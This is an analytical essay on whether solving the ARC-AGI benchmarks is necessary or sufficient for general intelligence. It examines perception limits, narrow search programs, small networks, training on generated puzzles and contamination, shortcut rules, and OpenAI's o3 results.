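The rules the models stated suggest that some of the failures had little to do with abstraction. When o3 worked from images and could also run Python code, it produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. On some puzzles, then, a model found the rule but failed to draw the answer. The models also often got the grid's size wrong. A grader who sees only the output grid can't distinguish such failures from a failure to find the rule.

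Wang and colleagues tried to separate seeing from reasoning by having the model describe each image in words before it attempted the puzzle. It described the images one at a time, so it couldn't compare them and work out the rule at that stage. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%, though it still failed about four puzzles out of five. They also examined 50 of the answers it gave without descriptions and traced 39 of the 44 errors to misperception. This method favours their hypothesis, however, because they attributed each error to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid might have reasoned badly even if it had read the grid correctly.

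Both experiments used tasks related to ARC-AGI rather than the benchmark itself, and the low scores came from images, whereas models usually take the test in text. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that models score lower when ARC-AGI grids are shown as images, because they confuse a cell with its neighbours. So trouble reading images isn't what held models back in the official tests of the grid versions.

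How a grid is written as text also matters, but less. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine text formats and found that a poor choice lowered performance by roughly 10%. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks and symbols, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from about 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of version 1, and from about 23% to 15% on those of version 2. Beger and colleagues call this test preliminary and take the drop as a sign that the model had become too used to the standard digits. Differences of this size could move a system across a threshold, but they don't explain why an otherwise very capable system would score close to zero.

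None of this refutes the requirement under the makers' definition of AGI. People can learn to see patterns in grids, so a system that can't do so lacks a human ability, whatever the cause. But the objection does undermine the common inference that a system with a low score can't reason abstractly.

A blind person is obviously a general intelligence but can't solve a coloured grid on a screen, so the requirement holds only if the test presents the tasks in a form the solver can take in. The test's makers have to make the same allowance for machines, and a developer whose system has failed could then always blame the format. Letting developers choose the format would solve this, provided they choose it before they see any scores.

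### Whether perception was the limit on version 3

The makers tried to keep perception out of version 3. *ARC-AGI-3* says the core challenge should be reasoning and offers evidence that perception wasn't holding models back. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The researchers worked with three public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on all the public games. In a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The paper calls this "clear evidence" that neither perceiving frames nor the format limits frontier models.

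The tr87 result shows that the format contained everything Opus 4.6 needed, and that the model could win with the right help. But besides a strategy, the Duke harness gave the model a way to run Python on the record of past frames, which it could use to pick out an object, compare two frames or count cells. If the model's problem had been making sense of a grid of 4,096 numbers, this is the kind of help that would have solved it. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, Python raised o3's score on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably for that reason. So the jump from 0% to 97.1% fits both the makers' explanation and the one they reject.

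The zero on bp35 doesn't decide between them either, because it doesn't show what went wrong. bp35 also had the lowest human completion rate of the public games, although most of the people who tried it got through at least six levels. The comparison better supports the makers' other conclusion, that success with a specially built harness in one game doesn't carry over to the next.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) concludes the opposite, that perception rather than planning decides performance on version 3. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the public game ls20 in different formats, with the same prompt. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the raw grid of numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given an image of the same grid. The human baseline is about ten. The comparison is well designed because only the format changed, but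 it was a single trial on one easy level.

His other evidence is less relevant. On a harder level of the same game, the model failed with screenshots alone, then won in six actions when it also got a written briefing. But the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which a player of version 3 has to find out. The win shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but it doesn't show that the model had failed earlier because it misread the screenshots.

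Banwait also built a system that converts each frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations before passing it to the model. On the hidden competition games, his early version scored at most 0.27 and the finished system scored 16.53. He also made other changes between the two versions, so not all of the gain comes from better perception. The system ran a smaller model on a single graphics processor, so its score is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do with the same help.

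The makers' claim that perception wasn't a limiting factor is stronger than their evidence for it. To settle the question, someone would have to run one frontier model on many hidden games in several formats, with everything else held constant.

### If AGI means doing most paid work

The argument so far assumes the makers' definition of general intelligence. Step 1 can't be used under the economic definition, which ARC Prize rejects. Solving puzzles on coloured grids is not a job, so a system could meet the economic definition and fail every ARC-AGI task without contradiction. It might still be true that any system able to do most paid work can also solve these puzzles, but that would be an empirical claim.

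There is a reasonable case that every general intelligence must be able to solve the tasks. Many jobs involve unfamiliar situations, with few examples and nobody to explain the rules. A system that can't cope with a new puzzle designed for beginners may not cope with a new client or a broken machine either. ARC Prize considers the ability to acquire skills and reason in general terms a prerequisite for an intelligence that can speed up innovation. If that's right, the requirement is most plausible for work such as scientific research, which largely involves things nobody has seen before.

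The word "most" weakens this case, because a system could do most paid work without doing the jobs that require the most adaptation. The field-by-field automation that the makers describe could produce such a system. If they are right that this automation doesn't require learning as efficiently as a person does, then AGI in the economic sense doesn't require solving ARC-AGI tasks on first sight.

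There is also weak evidence from early 2026 that a general intelligence need not solve the tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that AI systems had considerable commercial success as coding tools, and predicts that agents of this kind will eventually transform most of the economy. It also reports that no frontier model scored above 1% on version 3. These systems are far from a counterexample, because writing software is only one kind of work. A system that did most paid jobs but still failed the puzzles would be a counterexample under the economic definition of general intelligence.

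## How a system can score highly without general intelligence

A system that solved the ARC-AGI puzzles but plainly wasn't generally intelligent would be the clearest proof that solving them isn't sufficient for general intelligence. No system indisputably fits that description. But researchers have built narrow programs that solve a good share of the puzzles, and some evidence suggests that much more capable models owe part of their scores to something other than general ability.

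Suspicions of this kind are hard to settle, because a correct answer doesn't show how the solver got it. Roitblat gives the example of trying to cover a checkerboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been cut off, leaving 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Both answers are right, but the person's method also gives the answer for a larger board, while the computer has to start again. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which solver understood the problem. In the extreme case, Ned Block's imaginary look-up table, the solver has a stored response to everything.

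### Searching through hand-written operations

For several years, the best programs on version 1 worked like the computer with the dominoes. They searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as mirroring a grid or changing one colour to another, until one fitted the examples. With 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly, but ten billion sequences of five. The method therefore works best when the rules are short, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most tasks in version 1 take only one or two steps of reasoning.

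The program that won the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks this way. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this approach dominated for another three years, but progress was slow. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, put the best score in the 2022 and 2023 competitions, which their institute Lab42 hosted, at 30%. Such a program isn't generally intelligent because a person worked out in advance which kinds of change can happen in a grid, and the program can't solve a task that needs an operation missing from its library.

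The winning 2024 entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a neural network trains on each puzzle's examples before answering it. That December, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries, which combines their answers, could score 81% on the private tasks. That score is the closest that plainly narrow programs have come to the Grand Prize threshold of 85%, and it's well above the 60% that people averaged with two attempts at the public tasks.

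The 81% can't be attributed to search alone, because ARC Prize didn't say which entries were in the ensemble, and by then the strongest ones relied on neural networks. It also didn't say whether the ensemble had to choose between conflicting answers or got credit whenever any member was right. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a high score on version 1 requires general intelligence. The competitors had built their programs for these puzzles, and combining the programs only makes them better at solving such puzzles.

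### Tiny networks built for the puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the top paper award in the 2025 competition. It has 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas large language models have billions or even trillions. The network starts with a guess at the output grid and a block of numbers used as working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current guess, then updates the guess using the notes. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. GPT-4o, which is much larger and can discuss almost any subject, scored 5% on version 1.

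Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025) investigated where the model's score comes from. They ran the public copy of the model that ARC Prize had used for verification on the 400 public evaluation tasks. In the official procedure, the network answers 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by swapping colours and by rotating, mirroring or shifting the grids, and submits the most common answer. This voting accounts for about a quarter of the score, which fell from 40.00% to 29.25% without it. The repeated revision that gives the model its name mattered much less. The network scored 38.25% after the first round and 40.50% after the fourth.

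The network receives a tag that identifies each puzzle. When the researchers replaced the tags with a blank or random one, the network solved none of the 400 puzzles, although it still received the grids. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the tag retrieves a stored procedure for that particular puzzle. They haven't confirmed this by looking inside the network, and they don't think it had memorised the answers. But a person doesn't need a tag to solve a new puzzle, and it's unclear how this network would deal with a puzzle that had none.

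A second small network, CompressARC by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is harder to dismiss because it has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. For each puzzle, a fresh copy runs for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, searching for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, and then gives its answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% on the evaluation tasks of version 1 and 4% on version 2. Those scores can't come from stored knowledge of other puzzles. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, CompressARC brings very little experience to a task and still generalizes from a few examples. But it lacks scope, since each copy can do only one puzzle.

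The small number of examples per task seems to be the main thing holding such networks back. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a generator that produces ARC-style tasks along with as many examples of each as they like, and used it to make 1,600 new tasks. They then trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the examples. With three examples per task, it got 17.59% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4%. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63.48% with three examples. (The Tiny Recursive Model scored 7.43% on the same tasks, but without the voting and the variants that helped it so much elsewhere.)

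A small network with no knowledge of the world can beat a large language model at these puzzles if it gets eight times as many examples. ARC-AGI's designers rule this out by giving every solver the same few examples. A developer can't get more examples of a hidden task but can make many similar tasks.

### Practising on lookalikes

Roitblat described a crude form of this in 2025. People would label every grid pattern that fits the rules of ARC-AGI with the transformation it could illustrate. A model trained on the labels would only reproduce the labellers' decisions, so the labellers would have done the abstraction and the reasoning. Nobody could label every pattern, since there are 10^900 ways to fill a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours. But a developer needs only enough examples to cover the kinds of rule that people tend to invent.

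*ARC-AGI-3* describes a version that needs no labellers. A model generates puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A checking program rejects the wrong solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the right ones. The improved model then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks will resemble something the model has practised, so it will have little left to work out on the spot. The developer never needs to see the hidden tasks, as long as they are similar to the public ones.

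The makers believe that this has happened to both grid versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Their published evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While working on a puzzle, the model referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI, so the model must have picked up the colour code in training.

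This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks had been online since 2019. It isn't evidence that Google trained the model on generated puzzles, and it doesn't show what the model would have scored if it hadn't been familiar with the format. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't quantify how much this kind of overfitting helps. Beger and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on both grid versions and take the results as a sign that models have overfitted to the standard digits. But a model could also have practised the rules themselves, which would help it whatever symbols stood for the colours.

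Some competitors openly use generated puzzles. The NVARC team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model, synthetic puzzles and test-time training. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. NVARC scored 24% on the private tasks of version 2, so practice on this scale doesn't get a small model close to 85%.

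Large commercial models improved much faster. ARC Prize (2025) reported late that year that the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on version 2. By February 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* listed Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. Developers practising for the test could explain a 47-point jump in a few months, but so could much better reasoning, since reasoning models also became much better at mathematics and programming over the same period. The survey concludes that nobody can tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from contamination.

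Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on version 1, 68.8% on version 2 and 0.5% on version 3, which uses unfamiliar games instead of grid puzzles. These scores could mean either that the model mastered grid puzzles through practice alone, or that it became much better at reasoning but never learned to explore an unfamiliar game, which the grid versions don't test. A more informative experiment would use new grid puzzles that are equally hard for people but have rules of a kind that nobody has generated before.

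In April 2026, two months after the survey recorded the 84.6%, the makers' *ARC-AGI-3* paper said that even the latest reasoning models fall short of AGI and "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence". It argues that these models reason well only in fields they already know a lot about, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. The contrast is probably too sharp, because people also reason better about familiar things. But the makers' definition of intelligence supports their conclusion in another way, because a model that needed millions of practice puzzles to become good at grids acquired the skill less efficiently than a person does, however high it scores afterwards. Someone who cares only about what a system can do has less reason to discount the score.

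The makers also consider it real progress that such practice works. They say older language models could only repeat patterns close to their training data, while reasoning models can solve new tasks that differ somewhat more from those they have practised. If the makers are right, a score of 84.6% reflects a mixture of practice and adaptation in unknown proportions.

### The right grid from the wrong rule

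A model can also produce the correct grid using a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Beger and colleagues looked for this in their experiment with the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, in which models had to state their rule along with the grid. They compared each rule with the designers' own and marked it as intended if it captured the same idea, unintended if it fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples.

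In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and must return the middle one. A human participant wrote exactly that. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest. This rule fits every example and happens to give the right answer to the test, but it depends on which digit stands for which colour, and that choice is arbitrary. If the colours were renumbered, Claude's rule could easily fail, though anyone who understood the puzzle would still get it right.

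With grids given as text and Python available, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73.0%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The share was about the same as o3's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Claude. Excluding these answers lowers o3's score to about 55% and people's to about 68%, which puts people ahead.

The real gap may be smaller than the one between 27% and 7%, however. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19% of people's correct answers, because participants had left the rules out or described them unclearly. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%. That's unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't use a shortcut based on digits, and nobody has tested whether they would if they could.

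A model's stated rule also might not be the one it used. The researchers checked this by comparing rules with grids, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. Classifying the rules took some judgement, but four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules and agreed about 85% of the time on average. It seems safe to say that the models sometimes get credit for abstractions they haven't made, but find the intended rule for most of the puzzles they solve.

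Testing a solver on several inputs per puzzle is another way to catch an accidental rule. Most ARC-AGI tasks have one or two test inputs, but Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their tasks ten. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of the ten right on 93% of the tasks and all ten on only 23%. A benchmark with a single test input per task would make the model look much more reliable than it is. The model may still have had the right rule on tasks where it missed some inputs, since a solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong on average would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

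The same paper contains evidence that models do form abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples, and tested whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produce similar activity. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model's activity reflects the kind of change a puzzle involves, beyond how its grids look. Because the researchers didn't interfere with this activity, it is unknown whether the model uses the information to produce its answer.

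### Puzzles that let the solver check its work

In all the routes so far, the system does something less impressive than the makers had hoped. Responding to o3's high score on version 1, Pfister and Jud argue that even solving the puzzles as intended shows little, because the puzzles are an unusually easy kind of problem. They give two main reasons.

ARC-AGI tasks come already framed. The goal is to find the simplest rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the rule will combine a few basic notions such as objects and symmetry. In most problems outside the laboratory, a large part of the work is deciding what matters and how to represent it. For example, someone planning a journey has to decide whether cost, time or comfort matters most before comparing routes.

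The other reason is that the solver can test a candidate rule before submitting an answer. It applies the rule to the example inputs and checks whether it produces the right outputs. A system with enough computing power can therefore try many wrong rules before finding one that works. Pfister and Jud contrast this with a coffee machine, where pressing the wrong combination of buttons spoils the drink. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but whoever writes the simulation must already understand the machine quite well.

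Later results support their point about checking. The developer Poetiq wrote software that has a commercial model propose, check and revise its solutions to a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues expect similar improvements in other fields, but only where something can supply feedback on each attempt.

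Several rules can fit the same examples, so Pfister and Jud go too far when they write that a rule is correct exactly when it gives the right output for every example. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, one puzzle asked the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. That rule worked on all the examples but produced the wrong grid for the test. Checking eliminates most bad rules, but the solver still has to choose sensibly among those that remain, and that choice is a large part of what the puzzles are supposed to measure. People also check their ideas against the examples, so doing this isn't evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, but the machine may need to try more ideas than a person does.

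Version 3 addresses part of the criticism. A new game comes with no worked examples and no stated goal, so players have to frame the problem for themselves. Every move counts, including those made to explore the game. The score for each level is the squared ratio of the human baseline to the player's number of moves, with a cap for players who beat the baseline. A player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one who takes ten times as many would get 1%. In official tests of commercial models, the foundation stops a run when it reaches five times the human baseline.

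Some trial and error remained. In the 2025 preview competition, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen, so it wasted fewer actions. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had visited. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed search that relied on finding a winning combination by chance. For the full benchmark, the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for opening levels.

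Reasoning between moves, calls to software tools and retries inside the model still don't count as moves, though. Once a player has worked out how a game behaves, it can test thousands of plans internally, or in a program it has written, and then carry out the best one. Pfister and Jud's objection to massive trialling applies here too, but less strongly, because they accept that simulation works in a world the solver already understands, and in version 3 the solver has to gain that understanding from a limited number of moves.

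The problems are also still narrow. Pfister and Jud sketch a benchmark of ten unrelated worlds, each of which a system may enter only once. In one it controls a robot that has to build housing for astronauts in a simulation of Mars. In another it has to make a chemical element on a gas planet with four dimensions of space, and in a third it forecasts how well a new product will sell. Version 3 has far more than ten games, but they all take place on a 64-by-64 grid with a handful of controls. A system that mastered them might be unable to do anything that involves language or other people. Even success in the ten worlds wouldn't be conclusive, because Pfister and Jud concede that a developer could in theory train a system for the kinds of world that people can imagine and simulate.

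### What secrecy, cost limits and move counts rule out

ARC-AGI's makers can reply that they anticipated most of this. Chollet warned in his 2019 paper, as quoted by Roitblat, that optimizing for a metric "often leads to tradeoffs and shortcuts", and the foundation has added safeguards with each version. These safeguards work much better against some routes to a high score than others.

Hidden tasks prevent a system from storing the answers, provided nobody leaks the tasks, but they protect less well against developers who make repeated attempts. Pfister and Jud report that competitors could run their programs on the private tasks of version 1 several hundred times, and so find out by trial which changes raised the score. A fresh set of tasks solves that problem, but developers can still practise on similar tasks. The makers therefore now deliberately make the hidden games of version 3 unlike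 the public ones, so that generating many variations on the 25 public games would be poor preparation for the hidden ones.

A more ambitious developer could have a model invent games of every conceivable kind for training. The training loop that the makers describe needs a reliable way to check success, and a game provides one because it records when the player wins. The games would need to be numerous and varied but not good, which makes the task easier, because even the foundation's own studio often found it harder to come up with ideas for good games than to program them. It is an open question whether practice on the invented games could cover the hidden ones.

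Limits on cost make exhaustive search impractical. NVARC's winning system ran for about $0.20 per task in 2025, while o3's most expensive run in December 2024 cost thousands of dollars per task. But as Pfister and Jud point out, these limits apply to the test run, not to training. A developer can spend heavily on practice puzzles beforehand and still have a system that is cheap to run during the test. In terms of Chollet's definition, the competition limits the resources a system uses while solving a task, but not the experience it gained from training.

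Counting moves discourages blind searching within a game. It probably also makes accidental rules less of a problem than they were with grids. A player who has misunderstood a game may get through the first level, but the later levels combine everything that came before, so the misunderstanding is likely to cause mistakes eventually and use up extra moves. Nobody has checked this by asking models to explain the games they win.

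Systems built specifically for the benchmark have scored much lower on its later versions. On hidden tasks, the best results were 81% for the ensemble on version 1, 24% for NVARC on version 2 and 12.58% in the preview of version 3. The conditions differed too much for an exact comparison, and competitors had years to work on version 1. Still, the figures suggest that version 3 is much harder than version 1 for a narrow program to pass, so passing it would be stronger evidence of general intelligence.

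Developers may also have prepared general-purpose models for the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the official leaderboard is for systems without special preparation, and that the foundation will discount gains from targeting the benchmark "to the extent possible". The foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, but it reaches commercial models through their owners' interfaces, and a model may still use tools behind those interfaces. The foundation can record every move a model makes in a game, but it has to rely on the developer's account of what the model was trained on.

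## The first high score: OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

For most of 2024, no commercial model had come close to solving ARC-AGI, so it was easy to say that solving it wouldn't prove general intelligence. On 20 December, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented results for o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. With enough computing power, it scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks of version 1, above the 85% that the Grand Prize requires. In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet wrote that the benchmark is "not an acid test for AGI", and that its makers had repeated this "dozens of times this year".

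If ARC-AGI's makers said before o3 was tested that a pass would not prove AGI, that view was part of their theory of what the benchmark measures, but if they said it only afterwards, it could be an excuse for not accepting the result.

### What the makers said before o3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thought that if a program could solve the puzzles at a human level, people would be able to program it by showing it a handful of examples, and it could do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He expected its scope to be "close to that of human cognition" because it would start from the same core knowledge as people do. As evidence, he noted that people's scores on similar psychometric tests predict how well they do on other cognitive tasks.

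That evidence is weaker than it looks, for a reason Chollet gives elsewhere in the same paper. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because people have to use their general intelligence to learn chess. A chess program or a puzzle solver may have acquired its skill without general intelligence, so a correlation found in people may not hold for machines.

Chollet called his own claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's hopes in 1973 that progress in computer chess would carry over to other abilities. He also acknowledged that nobody had established whether success on the benchmark predicts success at anything else, and that there might be shortcuts that required no intelligence. Most importantly, he distinguished three levels of generalization: local (robustness), broad (flexibility) and extreme (general intelligence). He designed the benchmark to measure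 broad generalization, so even a solution that used no shortcuts would fall one level short of general intelligence.

The June 2024 announcement of the prize competition was bolder. In it, ARC Prize (2024) called ARC-AGI "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence" and placed a solution "on the critical path towards AGI". The second phrase suggests that solving the benchmark is a necessary step, but ARC Prize didn't say whether a solution would itself be AGI.

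Chollet did deny it in an interview released the same day. In *Francois Chollet* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he would conclude if the biggest language model of the following year scored 80%. Chollet doubted that this would happen, and said that if it did, you would have to look at how the developers had achieved it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could rely on memorisation. When Patel later asked whether 80% would mean we were on track for AGI, Chollet replied, "Quite possibly, yes", though he wanted to see a model whose training data didn't try to anticipate the test. Near the end, he said that even a solution trained only on core knowledge wouldn't necessarily be AGI "in and of itself", though it would probably be "a huge milestone" on the way there.

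So six months before o3, the makers had explicitly denied that even the most legitimate kind of solution to ARC-AGI would be enough to show general intelligence. It is harder to confirm that they repeated this dozens of times. The denial is missing from the launch announcement and from ARC Prize's home page that autumn, which described ARC-AGI as "the only formal benchmark of AGI".

The makers' framing of the competition also fits badly with the denial. According to ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024), they started from the hypothesis that AGI requires new ideas, and put up over a million dollars "to prove it wrong". But a team that solved the puzzles with existing methods would have shown only that the puzzles don't require new ideas, since AGI might still require them for whatever it involves beyond solving puzzles. The competition could refute the hypothesis only if solving the benchmark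 was nearly sufficient for AGI. In early December, two weeks before o3's result, ARC Prize (2024) still described the prize as a test of whether AGI needs new ideas.

Some outsiders had also said that solving the puzzles wouldn't be enough. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, doubted in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that it was "the golden ticket to achieving AGI, whatever AGI is". *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a system that had learned to reason on these puzzles might fail in more complex environments, and might lack the parts of intelligence other than reasoning. But the paper concedes that it isn't easy to imagine how a solver could work without human-level reasoning.

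### How ARC Prize tested o3

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 in two settings. The model produced six samples (separate attempts) per task in one setting and 1,024 in the other, which used about 172 times as much computing power.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
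| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones. In both settings, o3 used about 56,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt on the semi-private tasks. Making about 170 times as many attempts roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private tasks and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public ones. ARC Prize could only guess how the model got from a thousand attempts to an answer.

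The costs are rough estimates. According to a press article, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, OpenAI asked the organisers not to publish the exact figures. ARC Prize has since revised its estimates twice, in March and December 2025, each time using the price of a different OpenAI model. The current estimate uses $80 per million tokens. The $167 per task in the table seems to be left over from the March revision, since that run would cost about $22 per task at the current price.

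ARC Prize put o3's 75.7% score at the top of its public leaderboard because the run had cost less than the $10,000 limit. The leftover figure implies a March price of about $600 per million tokens, at which the same run would have cost about $20,000. Whether o3 met the limit therefore depended on a price that nobody outside OpenAI knew.

A hundred tasks is also a small sample. If the semi-private tasks are like a random selection of such puzzles, the margin of error on the 87.5% is plus or minus six or seven points, so the true success rate could be slightly below 85%.

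If the people tested by LeGris and colleagues are a fair sample, o3 was well ahead of the average person. On the public evaluation tasks, o3 scored 82.8% even in its cheaper setting, while people given two attempts scored 60.2%. o3's lead had looked narrow because the press article gave 84% as the typical human score, close to o3's 87.5%.

### What OpenAI trained it on

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks, and gave no more details. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) instead describes this as 75% of the version 1 dataset. If that wording is accurate, the training data must have included some public evaluation tasks, because the training set makes up only half of the public tasks. That would cast doubt on the 91.5% score but not on the semi-private scores.

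The rules allowed OpenAI to use the training set. In 2019, Chollet had suggested that developers could use it to familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge. He told Patel that some fine-tuning on such tasks was acceptable, but that surely nobody needed tens of millions. OpenAI didn't say whether it had also generated similar puzzles. Chollet had said that judging a high score would require knowing how the developers achieved it, and in December 2024 he didn't have that information. ARC Prize also hadn't tested a version of o3 without the extra training.

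In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of o3 that it said it hadn't trained directly on ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize, this version scored 53% on the semi-private tasks at its medium reasoning setting, down from 75.7% for the December version. The drop doesn't show how much training on ARC-AGI had helped, because the two models also differed in other ways. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat, and the model had less computing power available. It also failed to return answers for seven of the hundred tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

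### Three reasons for denying that o3 was AGI

"I don't think o3 is AGI yet", Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's announcement. He made three points in support:

- Passing ARC-AGI doesn't amount to achieving AGI.
- The model still failed on some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence.
- Early data suggested that o3 would do badly on version 2, which was due in early 2025.

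Only Chollet's point about passing the benchmark relies on the claim that passing isn't sufficient for general intelligence, and that point gives no reason to think that o3 isn't a general intelligence. His reasons for thinking so are o3's failures on easy tasks and his forecast, which both suggest that o3 doesn't meet a requirement for general intelligence.

The easy tasks came from the roughly 9% of public tasks that o3 couldn't solve even with 1,024 samples. ARC Prize called them straightforward for humans, published three examples and asked for help finding what they had in common, but its announcement didn't include figures for how many people can solve them. An average person fails about 40% of the public evaluation tasks, so leaving 9% unsolved can't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Chollet's argument works only if nearly everyone can solve the particular tasks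 o3 couldn't. LeGris and colleagues tested people on the same 400 tasks, so their data could help settle this.

The appeal to easy tasks also makes it unclear what counts as passing. If 85% is a pass, o3 passed in its expensive setting, and solving the easy tasks is a further requirement. If a pass means solving everything a capable person finds easy, o3 never passed, and its result doesn't help decide whether a system could pass without being a general intelligence.

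Chollet could also have argued that o3 was too inefficient to be AGI, since efficiency is part of the makers' definition. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, and the expensive run cost roughly 900 times as much by the current estimate. But he treated the cost as a drawback that would probably shrink within a few years. This was probably wise, because his definition of intelligence is mainly about how much experience a system needs, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much o3 had.

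### The forecast for version 2

Chollet predicted that version 2, which was still unfinished, could reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

The released o3 did far worse than that. ARC Prize reported 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium effort. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post from 2025, gives a later leaderboard figure of 3.0% for medium effort. At high effort, the model returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks and got 6% of those right. ARC Prize warned that these tasks were probably easier than the rest, so a complete run would likely score lower.

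The forecast about o3 was very probably right, although these results don't test it directly. ARC Prize tested a different model in December, and its April analysis gives no version 2 score for that model. To reach 30% on version 2, the December model would have had to score about ten times as high as the released model did at medium effort. On version 1, its best score was less than twice as high, though the ratio could be different on version 2.

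The prediction about people is harder to check. The published averages of 60% to 75% cover everyone who took part, so they don't show what a smart person would score.

Even so, the version 2 result is a much better reason than the version 1 failures to deny that o3 was a general intelligence. On version 1, o3 beat the average person but missed some tasks that people supposedly find easy. On version 2, its successor scored 3%, while ordinary participants got more than half of the answers right, so it would have failed even a requirement lenient enough for most people to meet.

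### What the makers conceded

Despite his reservations, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In June, the ARC Prize announcement had claimed that large language models don't really reason and that making them bigger would never enable them to learn new skills.

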